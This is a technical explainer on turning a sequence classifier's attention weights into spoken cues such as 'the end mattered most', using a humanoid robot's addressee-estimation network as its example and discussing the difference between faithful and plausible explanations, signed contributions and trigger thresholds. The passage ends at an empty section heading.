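# Turning attention over time steps into spoken explanations of a classifier's decision, and how these can mislead

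## What a verbal cue about time steps says

A verbal cue about time steps is a short spoken or written statement about which part of a sequence mattered most when a program classified it. *A Multi-Modal Explainability Approach for Human-Aware Robots in Multi-Party Conversation* (Bečková, Pócoš and colleagues, 2025) describes how iCub, a humanoid research robot, gives such cues in conversations with two people. While one person talks, the robot's camera records the speaker's face and posture, and a neural network estimates whom the speaker is addressing: the robot, someone to the left or someone to the right. When the utterance ends, the robot says that it relied on the speaker's non-verbal behaviour and names the part of the utterance (beginning, middle or end) that most affected its estimate. It then either answers or turns towards the person it estimates is being addressed.

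Verbal cues about time steps are easy to understand, but most of the difficulty in the subject starts with working out what would have to be true of the network for them to be correct.

### From a row of frames to a weighted sum

A sequence classifier is a model that reads an ordered series of inputs and assigns the whole series to one class. The inputs might be video frames, words or readings from a heart monitor. Each position in the series is a time step.

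Many sequence classifiers contain a recurrent network, which processes the steps one at a time and keeps a running summary, a list of numbers h. At step t, the network combines the previous summary with the new input x_t to get h_t = f(h_(t−1), x_t), using the same function f at every step. After the last step, a final layer turns the summary into one score per class, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score. This works well for classifying, but the decision is hard to explain because the final summary blends all the steps, and nobody can tell from it how much each one contributed.

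Attention supplies a number for each step. The model computes a representation v_i, again a list of numbers, for each of the k time steps, and a weight c_i to go with it. It then adds up the weighted representations:

u = Σ c_i v_i, for i from 1 to k

The result u represents the whole sequence and is the final layer's only input. A step's attention weight is the number by which the model multiplies that step's representation in this sum. The weights are usually positive and add up to 1, so if all k steps counted equally, each would get the uniform weight, 1/k.

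Take three steps, and let each representation have only two entries, evidence for "robot" and evidence for "left". Say the representations are (4, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 3), and the weights are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Then

u = 0.2 × (4, 1) + 0.5 × (1, 2) + 0.3 × (2, 3) = (1.9, 2.1)

and the classifier answers "left", narrowly. With uniform weights of 1/3 the sum would have been about (2.3, 2.0), and the answer "robot". So the weights do real work. A program that turned them into a cue would find the largest one, 0.5, at step 2, and would report that the middle mattered most.

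### Why use words at all

Importance values are usually displayed as a heat map, called a saliency map for images and text, which colours each part of the input according to its value. Engineers like these maps, but other people often learn little from them. *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025), a paper on explaining image classifiers, reports that users struggle to identify the objects in the highlighted regions. The iCub team also showed viewers a map of the parts of the speaker's face that the network was using, but nobody mentioned it in the open-ended comments. Bečková and colleagues suspect that viewers found the map hard to interpret, though they may just have found other things more worth mentioning.

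Highlighting is harder to interpret on a time series than on a photograph, because a coloured strip of sensor readings means little to someone who cannot read the sensor. The review *XAI Methods for Neural Time Series Classification* (2021) raises doubts about whether heat maps suit long series with many channels and proposes, among other things, textual explanations of the main factors.

Speech also needs no screen. The iCub demonstration had a 50-inch television behind the robot, which would be awkward outside a laboratory, in a restaurant for example, and people in conversation look at faces. Some listeners cannot use a screen well. In the user study of *See What I Mean?* (2025), the choice of colours significantly affected how visually impaired people worked with heat maps.

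Attention weights are also faster to obtain than saliency maps from Grad-CAM, a common method for producing them. Grad-CAM has to compute gradients, which takes another calculation backwards through the network after the classifier has answered, whereas the attention weights already exist by then. According to Bečková and colleagues, reading them out adds only a fraction to the computing time of the classification. That is fast enough for a robot that has to reply in the middle of a conversation.

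There is limited evidence that words help people understand a classifier's decision. In *Saliency Map Verbalization*, Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues (2023) filled sentence templates with the highest-scoring words from a text classifier's saliency maps, then asked ten people to rate the sentences and heat maps for ease of understanding on a seven-point scale. For film reviews, the sentences scored 4.67 and the heat maps 4.35. For news articles, the heat maps scored slightly higher, 5.02 to 4.90. The raters were also slightly worse at guessing the classifier's answer on film reviews from the sentences (87.5% correct) than from the heat maps (90.75%). All ten had a background in computational linguistics, so the study provides little evidence about laypeople.

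In a larger experiment, this time with laypeople, Nahulanthran, Tian and colleagues (2025, *Explaining Facial Expression Recognition*) asked 280 people to predict an emotion classifier's answers for a set of face images. Groups given a textual explanation, alone or next to a picture, predicted better than the group given no explanation; groups given only a visual explanation did not. But the text named facial movements, such as a raised inner brow or parted lips. This content may well be what helped, and "The end mattered most" has none of it.

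People's preference for worded explanations can also work against them. In *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024), a study of chest X-ray reading, 85 doctors and medical students ranked worded explanations highest and saliency maps lowest. Yet when the AI's advice was wrong, their accuracy was about 6 percentage points lower with worded explanations than with the maps, because they followed the wrong advice more often. Those explanations were full clinical sentences, far richer than iCub's, so the size of the effect may not carry over, but the result is still a reason to be careful about what a fluent sentence leads people to believe.

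### Three claims in one sentence

Suppose the robot announces that the end of the utterance mattered most. A listener can reasonably take this in at least three ways.

The claim about attention is that the weight was highest at the end. It describes numbers inside the network, which the program has just looked up.

The dependence claim is that the answer would have been different without the end. If the speaker had stopped a second earlier, or the camera had failed for that last second, the robot would have picked someone else.

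The timing claim is that the robot's leading answer was different until the last second, which determined the final answer.

"Mattered most" and "affected my estimate most" could each mean any of these. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (2022) describes the same gap in explanations that mark important parts of an input. The marking doesn't show how the classifier interpreted that part or what kind of change to it would have made a difference. People fill the gap with an assumption, and if it is wrong, they may later run into a contradiction. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) warns that users may also misread explanations shown as pictures. It sorts saliency maps by the question each one answers, such as "why class A?" or "why A rather than B?"

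The ambiguity matters because the three claims can refer to different stretches of time. In a simplified example with four time steps, each step's representation is a single number, positive if it favours "robot" and negative if it favours "left", and the sign of the weighted sum decides the answer. The speaker faces the robot, turns sharply to the left, turns partway back, and finishes with the head only slightly towards the robot. The network gives the last step twice the weight of each of the others, perhaps because its image is sharper.

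| Step | Weight | Evidence | Weight × evidence | Running total | Total without this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | +2.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | −3.0 | −0.6 | −0.1 | +0.9 |
| 3 | 0.2 | +1.0 | +0.2 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| 4 | 0.4 | +0.5 | +0.2 | +0.3 | +0.1 |

The full total is +0.3, so the answer is "robot". The highest weight is at step 4, so the attention claim is true of the end. The last column shows the effect of removing each step in turn. Only removing step 1 brings the total below zero and changes the answer to "left", so the dependence claim is true of the beginning. The running total starts positive, falls below zero at step 2, and is positive from step 3 onwards. The answer became final at step 3, so the timing claim is true of the middle.

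One utterance, three correct cues, and each names a different part. (Rescaling the remaining weights so that they again add up to 1 would change the size of these totals but never their sign. A real network would compute new weights for the shortened sequence, which is why nobody can do this check on paper for a real classifier.)

The claims can also agree, as in the earlier three-step example, where the middle step had the highest weight and removing it changes the answer from "left" to "robot". Sometimes no single step satisfies the dependence claim. If the speaker looks straight at the robot both early and late, either look may be enough on its own, so the answer stays the same if either one is removed.

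Most listeners probably want the dependence claim. Users in *Interactivity x Explainability* wanted to know why a region counted as important and to explore the causes. For time series, *Time Series Model Attribution Visualizations as Explanations* (2021) argues that importance maps suit domain experts, and that everyone else needs counterfactuals, which explain how the input would have to change for the answer to change. *Causal explanations for robot decisions and beliefs* (2026) likewise holds that a robot explaining itself must consider the causal reasons for its behaviour, which are spread over a sequence of decisions. But a program that has only read the attention weights has checked only the attention claim.

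iCub's network produces a new estimate every 0.8 seconds from all the frames so far, and the robot acts on the last one. For any utterance long enough to yield several estimates, a log of them would show when the answer stopped changing, to the nearest 0.8 seconds. But the verbal cue comes from the attention weights, so a listener who takes "the end" to mean "that is when I made up my mind" is inferring something the program did not measure.

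### Faithful and plausible

People often confuse two terms for judging explanations, "plausible" and "faithful". Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process. A cue about time steps is faithful in a narrower sense if it correctly describes what the classifier's output depended on.

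An explanation can have either property without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and so do better with the system, but the highlights would still have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. So neither users' approval nor their improved performance can establish that an explanation is faithful. As a high-stakes example, they describe a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false explanation of it.

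Attention weights have often been accepted as explanations because they are part of the model's calculation, not a separate program's guess afterwards. Bečková and colleagues call their attention modules inherently explainable. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against taking such claims on trust, and they name attention as a case where later work cast doubt on the claim. In the toy sequence, "The end mattered most" reports the weights correctly, and it sounds right because the speaker did finish by facing roughly towards the robot. But it is unfaithful to the model, since the answer depended on the beginning. Feldhus and colleagues use the term "explainer-faithfulness" for reporting the importance values accurately, whether or not those values explain the model's decision.

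Faithfulness can be a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no explanation method will be faithful on every input, and they ask instead how faithful a method is for a given task or kind of input. For a robot's cues, we can measure this as the share of utterances in which the answer depended on the named part.

A program produces a verbal cue in four operations. It reads one attention weight per time step from the network. It averages the weights over a few neighbouring steps and continues only if the average exceeds the uniform weight by a set margin, the trigger threshold. It then determines whether those steps lie in the beginning, middle or end, and puts the name of that region into a sentence. None of these operations tests whether the classifier's output depends on those steps or when its answer settled. Testing these claims afterwards requires extra runs of the classifier.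 A deletion test gives evidence about dependence by removing or replacing time steps and measuring how the output changes. A prefix test gives evidence about timing by running the classifier on the first step alone, then on the first two, and so on, to see when the answer settles. Researchers have to ask listeners which of these claims they hear in the sentence.

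## Getting one weight for each time step

A program can read attention weights out of a network only if the network computes them, and some classifiers don't. Bečková and colleagues first trained a version of their network without attention, then replaced three of its parts with ones that produce weights. One of these supplies the weight for each frame. Other designs get their per-step weights elsewhere, so the explanation "the end mattered most" means something different in each design.

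### Inside the robot's network

For every video frame, the network receives a 50-by-50-pixel image of the speaker's face and 54 numbers describing the speaker's posture. The posture numbers come from pose-estimation software, which gives two coordinates and a confidence score for each of 18 points on the body.

A vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into small squares and relates them to one another, turns the face image into an embedding, f_t, which is a list of 185 numbers. A small fully connected network turns the posture into another embedding, p_t. The two embeddings have the same length so that the network can score them in the same way and add them together.

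To combine them, the network first gives each embedding v a score:

score(v) = wᵀ ReLU(Wv + b)

Training determines the values of W, w and b, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The softmax function then turns the two scores into weights by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the two results. The weights are therefore always positive and add up to 1. With weights s_f for the face and s_p for the posture, the combined embedding for the frame is r_t = s_f f_t + s_p p_t.

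Next, the network multiplies each r_t by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. Attention usually compares each query separately with the keys, and the closeness of each match sets how much of the corresponding value the network uses. In iCub's network, a gated recurrent unit (GRU) first reads the frames' queries in order. A GRU is a recurrent network with learned controls over how much of its old summary to keep. Its final summary becomes the single query q for the whole sequence, according to *Robustness, attention and explainability of neural networks* (Pócoš, 2024), a dissertation by one of the robot's designers.

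The network then scores each frame by multiplying its key by q, entry by entry, and adding up the products. With the keys of all frames stacked in a matrix K, this is

c = Kq

The entries of c are the weights in the sum u = Σ c_i v_i. The last layer turns u, a list of 81 numbers, into three scores, for "robot", "left" and "right".

### The missing softmax

Nothing in the formula c = Kq keeps the weights positive or makes them add up to 1. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022), which the robot's designers followed, separates the calculation into a scoring step and an alignment step, and puts the softmax in the alignment step. Bečková and colleagues printed no alignment step for the frame weights in the first version of their paper (2024), and the 2025 version and Pócoš's dissertation have the same formula. All three do include the softmax that weighs the face against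 the posture.

The weights that Bečková and colleagues report suggest that the model uses a softmax, although the printed formulas don't show one. The mean weight for sequences of ten frames is 0.1, which a softmax guarantees because its ten outputs add up to 1. Raw scores could have a different mean, such as 3 or −0.2. The rule for triggering a cue also compares the weights with 1/k, which would be an odd thing to do with raw scores.

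The paper does not specify whether the network applies the softmax to the scores before the weighted sum or the designers applied it afterwards to make the scores readable. If they applied it afterwards, the weights behind the cue would not be the numbers by which the network multiplied the values. A frame with a negative score, which the network subtracted from the sum, would then appear in the readout with a small positive weight. Bečková and colleagues have published their trained networks and, in a separate repository, their code, so anyone who wants to build on the method can check where the softmax is applied.

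Pócoš concludes from the mean weight of 0.1 and the small spread around it that the network has learned to consider all frames equally. If the weights come from a softmax, only the small spread supports this conclusion, because the mean would be the same even if the network put all its weight on one frame.

### Values from one frame, weights from all of them

Each value v_i comes from r_i alone, so it contains information only from frame i. The weight c_i also depends on q, which the GRU computes from every frame, so changing the last frame can change the weight of the first.

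Suppose three frames have the keys (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1), and the GRU ends with q = (1, 0). The scores are 2, 0 and 1, and a softmax turns them into weights of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. If the speaker moves differently in the third frame, q might become (0, 1) instead. (The third key would normally change too, but keeping it fixed shortens the arithmetic.) The scores are then 0, 2 and 1, and the weights are 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. The cue switches from "the beginning" to "the middle", even though the speaker's movement changed only in the third frame.

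So when iCub names the middle, the frames there did get the largest weights, and what the network multiplied by those weights came only from those frames. This isn't true of many attention models. But a frame can also influence the answer through q, and its weight doesn't measure that influence.

The GRU is also the only part of this design that depends on the order of the frames. Shuffling the frames would reorder the keys and values without changing them, and only q would differ. The order of head positions in a turn of the head can therefore affect the answer only by changing the weights. Since the weights stay close to uniform, the network nearly takes a plain average of its frames.

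### Accuracy with and without attention

Bečková and colleagues used recordings of ten conversations about paintings between two people and a Nao, a smaller humanoid robot. They trained each network on nine conversations and tested it on the tenth, until every conversation had been used once for testing. They repeated the whole procedure five times from different random starting points. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of sequences assigned to a class that belong there with the share of sequences in that class that the network finds.

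The network with all three attention parts scored 79.40% (standard deviation 1.06 percentage points), and the network with none scored 79.51% (0.56 points). Given those standard deviations, the difference is not meaningful. Both networks beat the best earlier result, 75.01%.

The designers also tried the six combinations in between, an exercise known as an ablation study. Arranging the eight scores in pairs isolates the part that produces the frame weights:

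| Network for the face | Face and posture | F1 without frame attention | F1 with frame attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | Joined end to end | 79.5% | 79.8% |
| Convolutional | Weighted sum | 80.0% | 81.5% |
| Vision transformer | Joined end to end | 80.5% | 78.4% |
| Vision transformer | Weighted sum | 79.1% | 79.4% |

Both columns average 79.8%. Bečková and colleagues tuned each network separately, so the pairs differ in more than the attention, but there is no sign that frame attention raises or lowers accuracy. They recommend the simpler parts for anyone who doesn't need explanations, because the attention parts take more computation.

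Equal accuracy shows only that the network classifies as well with the weights as without them. The weights could still carry almost no information. The weights for face and posture show how this can happen. In the published network, they average 0.5 each, with a standard deviation of 0.04. Pócoš reports a deviation of only 0.008 for the best trained model and concludes that such weights give no valuable feedback. But when he replaced the vision transformer with a convolutional network and used a GRU without attention, the posture weight averaged about 0.62, with a deviation of 0.15. The deviation also shrank as the embeddings grew longer (a correlation of −0.87 between the embeddings' length and the logarithm of the deviation).

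Bečková and colleagues conclude that designers should tune a network for expressive explanations as well as for accuracy. I would be careful with that advice if the aim is a truthful cue, because more variation in the weights gives a program more to report but doesn't make the weights more accurate.

Accuracy also fell when the robot changed from Nao to iCub. When trained only on the Nao recordings, the network correctly classified 66.31% of the sequences from iCub's cameras, so the designers retrained it on both sets. In live sessions with 122 utterances, the retrained network reached an F1 score of 85.56% over all its estimates, but 80.64% over the final estimates, which the cues explain. About one final estimate in five was wrong, and a cue can accompany a wrong estimate just as easily.

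### Other places to find a weight

An older design puts attention on top of a recurrent network. In the usual form, described in *An Attentive Survey of Attention Models* (2019), one function scores each of the network's running summaries, h_i, and another, most often a softmax, turns the scores into weights. According to *Self-Attention* (2018), a paper on classifying the sentiment of texts, the method comes from machine translation. In translation, the query is the current state of the part of the network that writes the translation, so the weights change with each word it writes. A classifier gives a single answer, so it needs only one set of weights.

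In this design the weight multiplies h_i, which summarises every step up to i. Suppose a speaker turns to the left in frame 3 and then keeps still. The network may carry that information forward in its summary and give the highest weight to frame 10. Although "the end mattered most" would be true of the summaries, it would mislead a listener about the video, because the turn happened in frame 3. Some recurrent networks also read the sequence backwards, so each summary can contain information from the whole sequence and a high weight hardly identifies a particular moment. iCub's network avoids this problem by taking its values from single frames.

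Transformers have no running summary. Each step has its own query, which the network compares with the keys of all the steps, so ten frames produce 100 weights instead of ten. One way to get a single weight per frame is to add a pooling layer at the end that uses one query to form a weighted sum, much as iCub's network does. Another is to add a summary token to the sequence, which the classifier bases its decision on. A program can then look up how much weight this token gives to each position. Pócoš does this with images in another part of his dissertation, where each position is a square of the picture.

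Either way, information from different time steps has usually mixed by the time the network computes these weights. *Bayesian Attention Modules* (2020) describes how each layer in a stack of attention layers computes its queries, keys and values from the output of the layer below. That output is already a mixture of steps. A high weight on position 7 in the last layer means that the summary drew heavily on whatever the network had stored at position 7, which may have come from frame 2.

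Each layer of a transformer also typically runs several attention calculations in parallel, called heads, and each head has its own weights. Averaging them gives one weight per time step, but the average can peak at a step where no head does. For example, if one head gives three steps the weights 0.58, 0.40 and 0.02, and another gives them 0.02, 0.40 and 0.58, the averages are 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30. The cue would name the middle step, although neither head gave it the most weight. Averaging also counts all heads equally, though later layers may use one heavily and another very little.

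Averaging over layers adds another problem, because the first layer's weights apply to single frames and the later layers' weights apply to mixtures of frames. Bečková and colleagues note that combining heads can make attention maps of a face more consistent. Pócoš merged the heads in each layer of his image classifier but still found it unclear how much the maps explained, because so many non-linear transformations come before the attention calculation.

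### Weights for and against an answer

Even a weight that belongs to exactly one frame has no direction. It multiplies everything in the frame's value, including evidence against the answer that the classifier finally gives. In the following example, the classifier scores each part of an utterance for "robot" and for "left", multiplies the scores by the attention weights and adds them up. ("Right" is far behind, so the table omits it.)

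| Part | Weight | Score for "robot" | Score for "left" | Weighted, "robot" | Weighted, "left" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning | 0.3 | +4 | +1 | +1.2 | +0.3 |
| Middle | 0.5 | −1 | +2 | −0.5 | +1.0 |
| End | 0.2 | +5 | +1 | +1.0 | +0.2 |
| Total | 1.0 | | | +1.7 | +1.5 |

The answer is "robot", and the highest weight is on the middle. But the middle lowers the total for "robot" and supplies most of the total for "left". If the middle were left out and the other weights stayed the same, "robot" would have won by 2.2 to 0.5. Someone who hears "I think you are talking to me, and the middle mattered most" will assume the speaker looked at the robot during the middle part.

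Early, Cheung and colleagues (2023) point out in *Inherently Interpretable Time Series Classification via Multiple Instance Learning* that plain attention weights measure importance across all classes rather than for a particular class. Their alternative, MILLET, treats a time series as a collection of time steps in which only the whole collection has a label. The network has to learn from those labels what each time step contributes.

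The version they recommend, conjunctive pooling, has two parts that read each step's representation independently. One gives the step an attention value a_j between 0 and 1. The other gives it a prediction ŷ_j, with one score per class. The output is the average of their products over the t steps:

Ŷ = (1/t) Σ a_j ŷ_j

The product a_j ŷ_j is the step's contribution to each class, and it can be negative. Apart from the division by t, the last two columns of the table use the same calculation. A cue program could report that the beginning counted most for "robot" and that the middle counted against it. It would need a different trigger rule from iCub's because MILLET's attention values don't have to add up to 1, so 1/k is no longer the natural baseline.

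One MILLET example has the same structure as the table. A network classifies an appliance as a washing machine, a tumble dryer or a dishwasher from its electricity use. It had learned to associate spikes above a certain level with tumble dryers. One washing-machine recording contained a few such spikes, and MILLET marked them as evidence against "washing machine", even though that was the answer. A plain attention weight could also have been high at the spikes, but it would not have shown whether they counted for or against "washing machine".

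Class-specific contributions did not reduce accuracy. Across 85 datasets and three types of network, conjunctive pooling averaged 84.6%, against 84.1% for networks that weight all steps equally. Early and colleagues also removed time points in order of their supposed importance and measured how quickly the prediction weakened, compared with removal in random order. MILLET did better on this test, with a best score of 6.00 against 5.71 for the equal-weight networks with a separate explanation method. Plain attention did poorly, as the researchers had expected. For ensembles of one network type, ResNet, however, the equal-weight version gave better explanations.

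Their convolutional networks originally padded each series with zeros on both sides. This created an artificial jump at the edges that biased the models towards the start and end, which could affect any cue that refers to either. Padding with a repeat of the first or last value reduced the bias.

For video, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Concepts in Motion*, derive the importance of a moment from the class scores themselves. Their system, MoTIF, cuts a video into short windows and compares each one with a list of named objects and actions, such as "bow" or "shoot". Attention then relates the windows to each other, separately for each of these concepts. Finally, a classifier gives every window t a score s_t for each class by adding up the contributions of the concepts and a constant. The importance of a window for a given class is

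π_t = exp(s_t/τ) / Σ exp(s_u/τ), with the sum over all windows u

This is a softmax again, but it operates on scores for a class, whereas attention applies it to matches between a query and keys. The setting τ controls how sharply the highest-scoring window stands out. With the "robot" scores from the table (4, −1 and 5) and τ = 1, the importance values are 0.27, 0.002 and 0.73. The middle all but disappears, and the end comes first. (In MILLET's calculation the beginning came first, because the attention weights counted as well.)

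The window that ranks first for "robot" has the highest score for "robot", but it may not support that answer, because the importance values are always positive and add up to 1. If every window counted against the class, the one that counted against it least would rank as the most important. A program therefore has to check the sign of s_t before it puts "because of" into a sentence.

MoTIF also has attention weights over time, and Knab and colleagues warn against treating a peak in them, on its own, as decisive visual evidence. The peak shows which windows the network used as context when it updated a concept. They interpret it together with whether the concept is present in the window and how much the concept contributes to the predicted class. This mixing of information across windows also affects π_t, since a high importance at the end may partly reflect information from the beginning.

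This transparency lowers accuracy more on some tasks than on others. On a set of breakfast-preparation videos, MoTIF reached 87.5% accuracy, against 75.8% for a version that averages the concepts over time. On Something-Something V2, where the classes depend on fine relations such as putting one thing onto another, one variant of MoTIF reached 41.9%. Another variant, with a video encoder that Knab and colleagues had adapted to the dataset, reached 44.8%, while a strong conventional video model reached 76.8%.

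iCub's network comes close to providing signed contributions already. If the last layer took u directly, each class score would be a sum with one term per frame, c_i (w · v_i), plus a constant, where w holds the last layer's weights for that class. A program could read off those terms almost as cheaply as the attention weights. But Bečková and colleagues apply a hyperbolic tangent, which squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1, to the last layer's inputs, and after that step the class score no longer splits exactly into one part per frame. Applying the function to each value before the sum would restore the split, at the cost of retraining the network and checking that it still classifies as well.

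## Setting the threshold for saying anything

Some frame always has the largest attention weight, even when the differences between frames are pure noise. A program that named the largest weight would produce a cue after every utterance, including those in which the network weighted all the frames almost equally. iCub's trigger threshold is meant to prevent this. Because iCub's weights stay close to uniform, small changes in the threshold have a large effect on how often people hear a cue and how informative it is.

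### The robot's rule

The program moves a sliding window along the utterance and averages the attention weights inside it. It triggers a cue if the average exceeds

1/k + θ

Here k is the number of frames, so 1/k is the uniform weight, and θ is the trigger threshold.

Bečková and colleagues don't state how long the window is. If it covers three frames in a sequence of ten, and θ = 0.02, the average weight in the window has to exceed 0.12, which is the uniform weight of 0.1 plus θ. The three frames together must then hold more than 36% of the total weight, compared with 30% if all frames were weighted equally.

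Averaging filters out isolated spikes. If one frame has a weight of 0.16 and the other nine share the rest equally, the best window averages only about 0.116, which is too low to trigger a cue. A lone frame would need a weight of nearly 0.18 to trigger one. That seems sensible for video at 12.5 frames per second, where a single odd frame may be a blink or a badly cropped face. However, the robot can also stay silent about a very brief but meaningful glance.

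A window that only just reaches the bar of 0.12 has had a modest effect on the calculation. Let A be the average of the values v_i inside the window and B their average over the other seven frames, and suppose the weights are equal within each group. Then

with uniform weights, u = 0.3A + 0.7B

with weights at the bar, u = 0.36A + 0.64B

Compared with uniform weights, attention moves the result by 0.06(A − B), which is 6% of the difference between the named stretch and the rest of the utterance. That can change a close decision but not a clear one, so saying "The end mattered most" overstates the effect of attention.

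Feldhus and colleagues measure how much such a sentence leaves out by its coverage, the share of the total importance carried by the parts an explanation mentions. At the bar, iCub's cue has a coverage of 36%, so almost two-thirds of the weight lies in frames it doesn't mention. In their study, people guessed the classifier's answer more accurately on film reviews with above-average coverage than on film reviews overall, by 4.7 percentage points with the template sentences and by 3.6 with heat maps. Reviews in which a few words dominate are probably easier to explain in any form, which is a reason to give cues only when the weight is concentrated.

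### Where the value 0.02 comes from

To see what a typical row of weights looks like, Bečková and colleagues collected the weights from ten-frame sequences of the Nao recordings. The weights followed a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.0055. They varied more when the frames differed more. The team attributes the small spread to the short sequences, since ten frames last less than a second and usually look much the same.

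The team then plotted how the probability of a cue at the end of a sequence depends on θ. This probability cannot increase as θ rises, because raising the threshold never adds a cue. They found that values above 0.02 gave cues that matched human expectations. With lower values, noise sometimes outweighed the useful information, and the cues were hard to verify.

A rough calculation suggests that noise alone could trigger cues. If θ were 0.005 and the weights varied at random with the reported spread, the chance that a given three-frame window triggers a cue would be between about 4% and 18%, depending on how similar neighbouring weights are. A ten-frame sequence contains eight such windows, so the chance of at least one cue in the sequence would be higher.

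At θ = 0.02, the same calculation gives a margin of 3.6 standard deviations for a single frame, and more for an average of frames that vary independently. If the window averages were also Gaussian, at most about one sequence in 900 would trigger a cue. So either cues were extremely rare on these short sequences, or the distribution has more extreme values than a Gaussian. The second seems more likely, because a mixture of many still sequences and a few lively ones would look roughly Gaussian in the middle but have longer tails.

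If that is right, most cues above 0.02 come from sequences in which the speaker visibly moved, which would explain why the cues match people's expectations. Someone who sees the speaker turn their head at the end, and then hears that the end mattered most, will find the cue reasonable. But the head turn could make the attention weights uneven even if the classifier's answer didn't depend on it.

Comparing the cues with human expectations therefore tests whether they are plausible, in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, but not whether they are faithful. Bečková and colleagues do not report how they made the comparison, for example how many people judged how many cues. Tuning θ until the cues look right could also remove faithful ones. If the network relied on something people would never expect, such as a change in the lighting, a faithful cue about it would look like noise, and the designer would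 raise θ to remove it.

The value may not carry over to another network either. Bečková and colleagues found that the frequency and quality of the explanations depended surprisingly strongly on the settings they chose for the network and its training. The spread of 0.0055 also describes the weights on the Nao recordings, not on iCub's own.

### The same threshold on a longer utterance

The live robot keeps adding frames until the speaker stops, so k grows with the length of the utterance. The uniform weight shrinks as k grows, but θ stays the same, and the rule becomes stricter relative to the uniform weight:

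| Frames (k) | Duration | Uniform weight | Bar with θ = 0.02 | Bar as a multiple of uniform | Bar at 1.2 times uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 s | 0.10 | 0.12 | 1.2 | 0.12 |
| 25 | 2 s | 0.04 | 0.06 | 1.5 | 0.048 |
| 50 | 4 s | 0.02 | 0.04 | 2 | 0.024 |
| 100 | 8 s | 0.01 | 0.03 | 3 | 0.012 |

Frames with 1.3 times the uniform weight would trigger a cue in a short utterance but not in a two-second one. However, longer utterances probably also have more uneven weights, because the speaker has more time to move, and this would make a cue more likely. Weights from long utterances are needed to tell which effect is larger.

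A relative threshold removes the first effect. Instead of adding a fixed amount to the uniform weight, the program multiplies it, and triggers a cue if the window's average exceeds

(1 + r)/k

A relative rule matches the robot's rule at k = 10 when (1 + r)/10 = 0.12, which gives r = 0.2. In general r = kθ, so a relative rule with r = 0.2 is the same as a threshold of θ = 0.2/k, which shrinks with length. The last column of the table gives the resulting bars.

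The window must also scale with the length of the utterance. With a relative threshold and a fixed three-frame window, an eight-second utterance would trigger a cue as soon as three frames in a row held more than 3.6% of the total weight. The robot would then announce that the end mattered most when 96% of the weight lay elsewhere. There would also be 98 windows instead of eight, giving about twelve times as many chances for noise to trigger a cue. If the window always covers 30% of the utterance, a cue means the same thing at any length, namely that 30% of the frames hold more than 36% of the weight.

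But a long window hides short events. Suppose three neighbouring frames in a sequence of 100 have three times the uniform weight and the others are equal. A 30-frame window around them averages 1.14 times the uniform weight, which is below the threshold. The rule would therefore miss a quarter-second glance at the robot, which could well be the moment that shows whom the speaker means. A program can try several window lengths, each with its own threshold. It is safest to set those thresholds by collecting weights from utterances of each length and checking how high the window averages go when nothing notable happens.

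*SSET* (2024), a method for classifiers that detect emotional states from time series, scores each window by how far the classifier's output drops and by the window's length. Shorter windows score higher because they are more informative to the user. Measuring the drop requires extra runs of the classifier, which iCub's rule avoids, but it makes the score depend on the output rather than on the attention weights.

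### Rules that always find something

Many programs choose the important steps of a sequence by comparing them with its other steps. The simplest way is to take a fixed share. In *Understanding Cell Fate Decisions with Temporal Attention*, Bürger, Gomes and colleagues (2026) studied which cells die under chemotherapy. They set the cutoff at the 90th percentile of each video's attention weights, so the top 10% of frames always count as high-attention. Every video needed both high-attention and low-attention frames because they wanted to compare the cell's appearance in the two groups. A robot that used the same rule would have a cue to mention for every utterance, even when the attention weights were nearly equal.

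Asking for a fixed number of steps has the same effect. In *Generating Natural Language Explanations for Deep Time Series Classification Models*, Pourghasem (2025) told a language model to list the three points that most influenced a classifier's decision. One test series contained nothing for the classifier to react to, and the language model still named three points even though the importance values were all zero or nearly zero.

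Feldhus and colleagues' method is closer to the robot's rule because it also averages over windows. Its threshold is the average score of the highest-scoring words in the same text, and the designer chooses what percentage of the words to include. The program then takes the phrases that pass the threshold, ranks them by coverage, and keeps those near the top. If no phrase qualifies, it uses the top-scoring one anyway, so it always has something to put into its sentence.

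All these rules depend on the order or pattern of the weights and ignore how large the differences are. Suppose three neighbouring weights out of ten are 0.1001 and the rest are slightly under 0.1. A top-three rule picks the same three frames as it would if their weights were 0.2. If the threshold is the average of the top half, the window passes in both cases, because shrinking all the differences lowers the threshold and the window's average together. The robot's rule distinguishes the two cases because its margin is the same for every sequence.

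Pourghasem eventually set the thresholds by pooling the absolute importance values from all test series and sorting them into three levels with k-means, an algorithm that groups values around a given number of centres, assigning each value to the nearest one. The two cutoffs lie halfway between neighbouring centres. With centres at 0.1, 0.5 and 1.5, for instance, values above 1.0 would count as strongly influential and values between 0.3 and 1.0 as moderately influential. Because the cutoffs come from the whole pool, a series with only small values can have no influential points. Pourghasem had already tried cutoffs chosen by eye and fixed percentiles, which marked too many points in some series and too few in others and needed new tuning for each dataset.

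K-means works best when most values are tiny and a few are large. iCub's weights have no clear gap between small and large values, and k-means returns three groups whether or not the data contain any. For a Gaussian distribution, the cutoffs fall about 0.61 standard deviations on either side of the mean. With the weights that Bečková and colleagues report, the upper cutoff would be 0.1034, and 27% of frames would count as strongly influential. A designer using k-means on attention weights should check their distribution first, and multiply each weight by the length of its sequence before pooling sequences of different lengths.

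### Measuring how even the weights are

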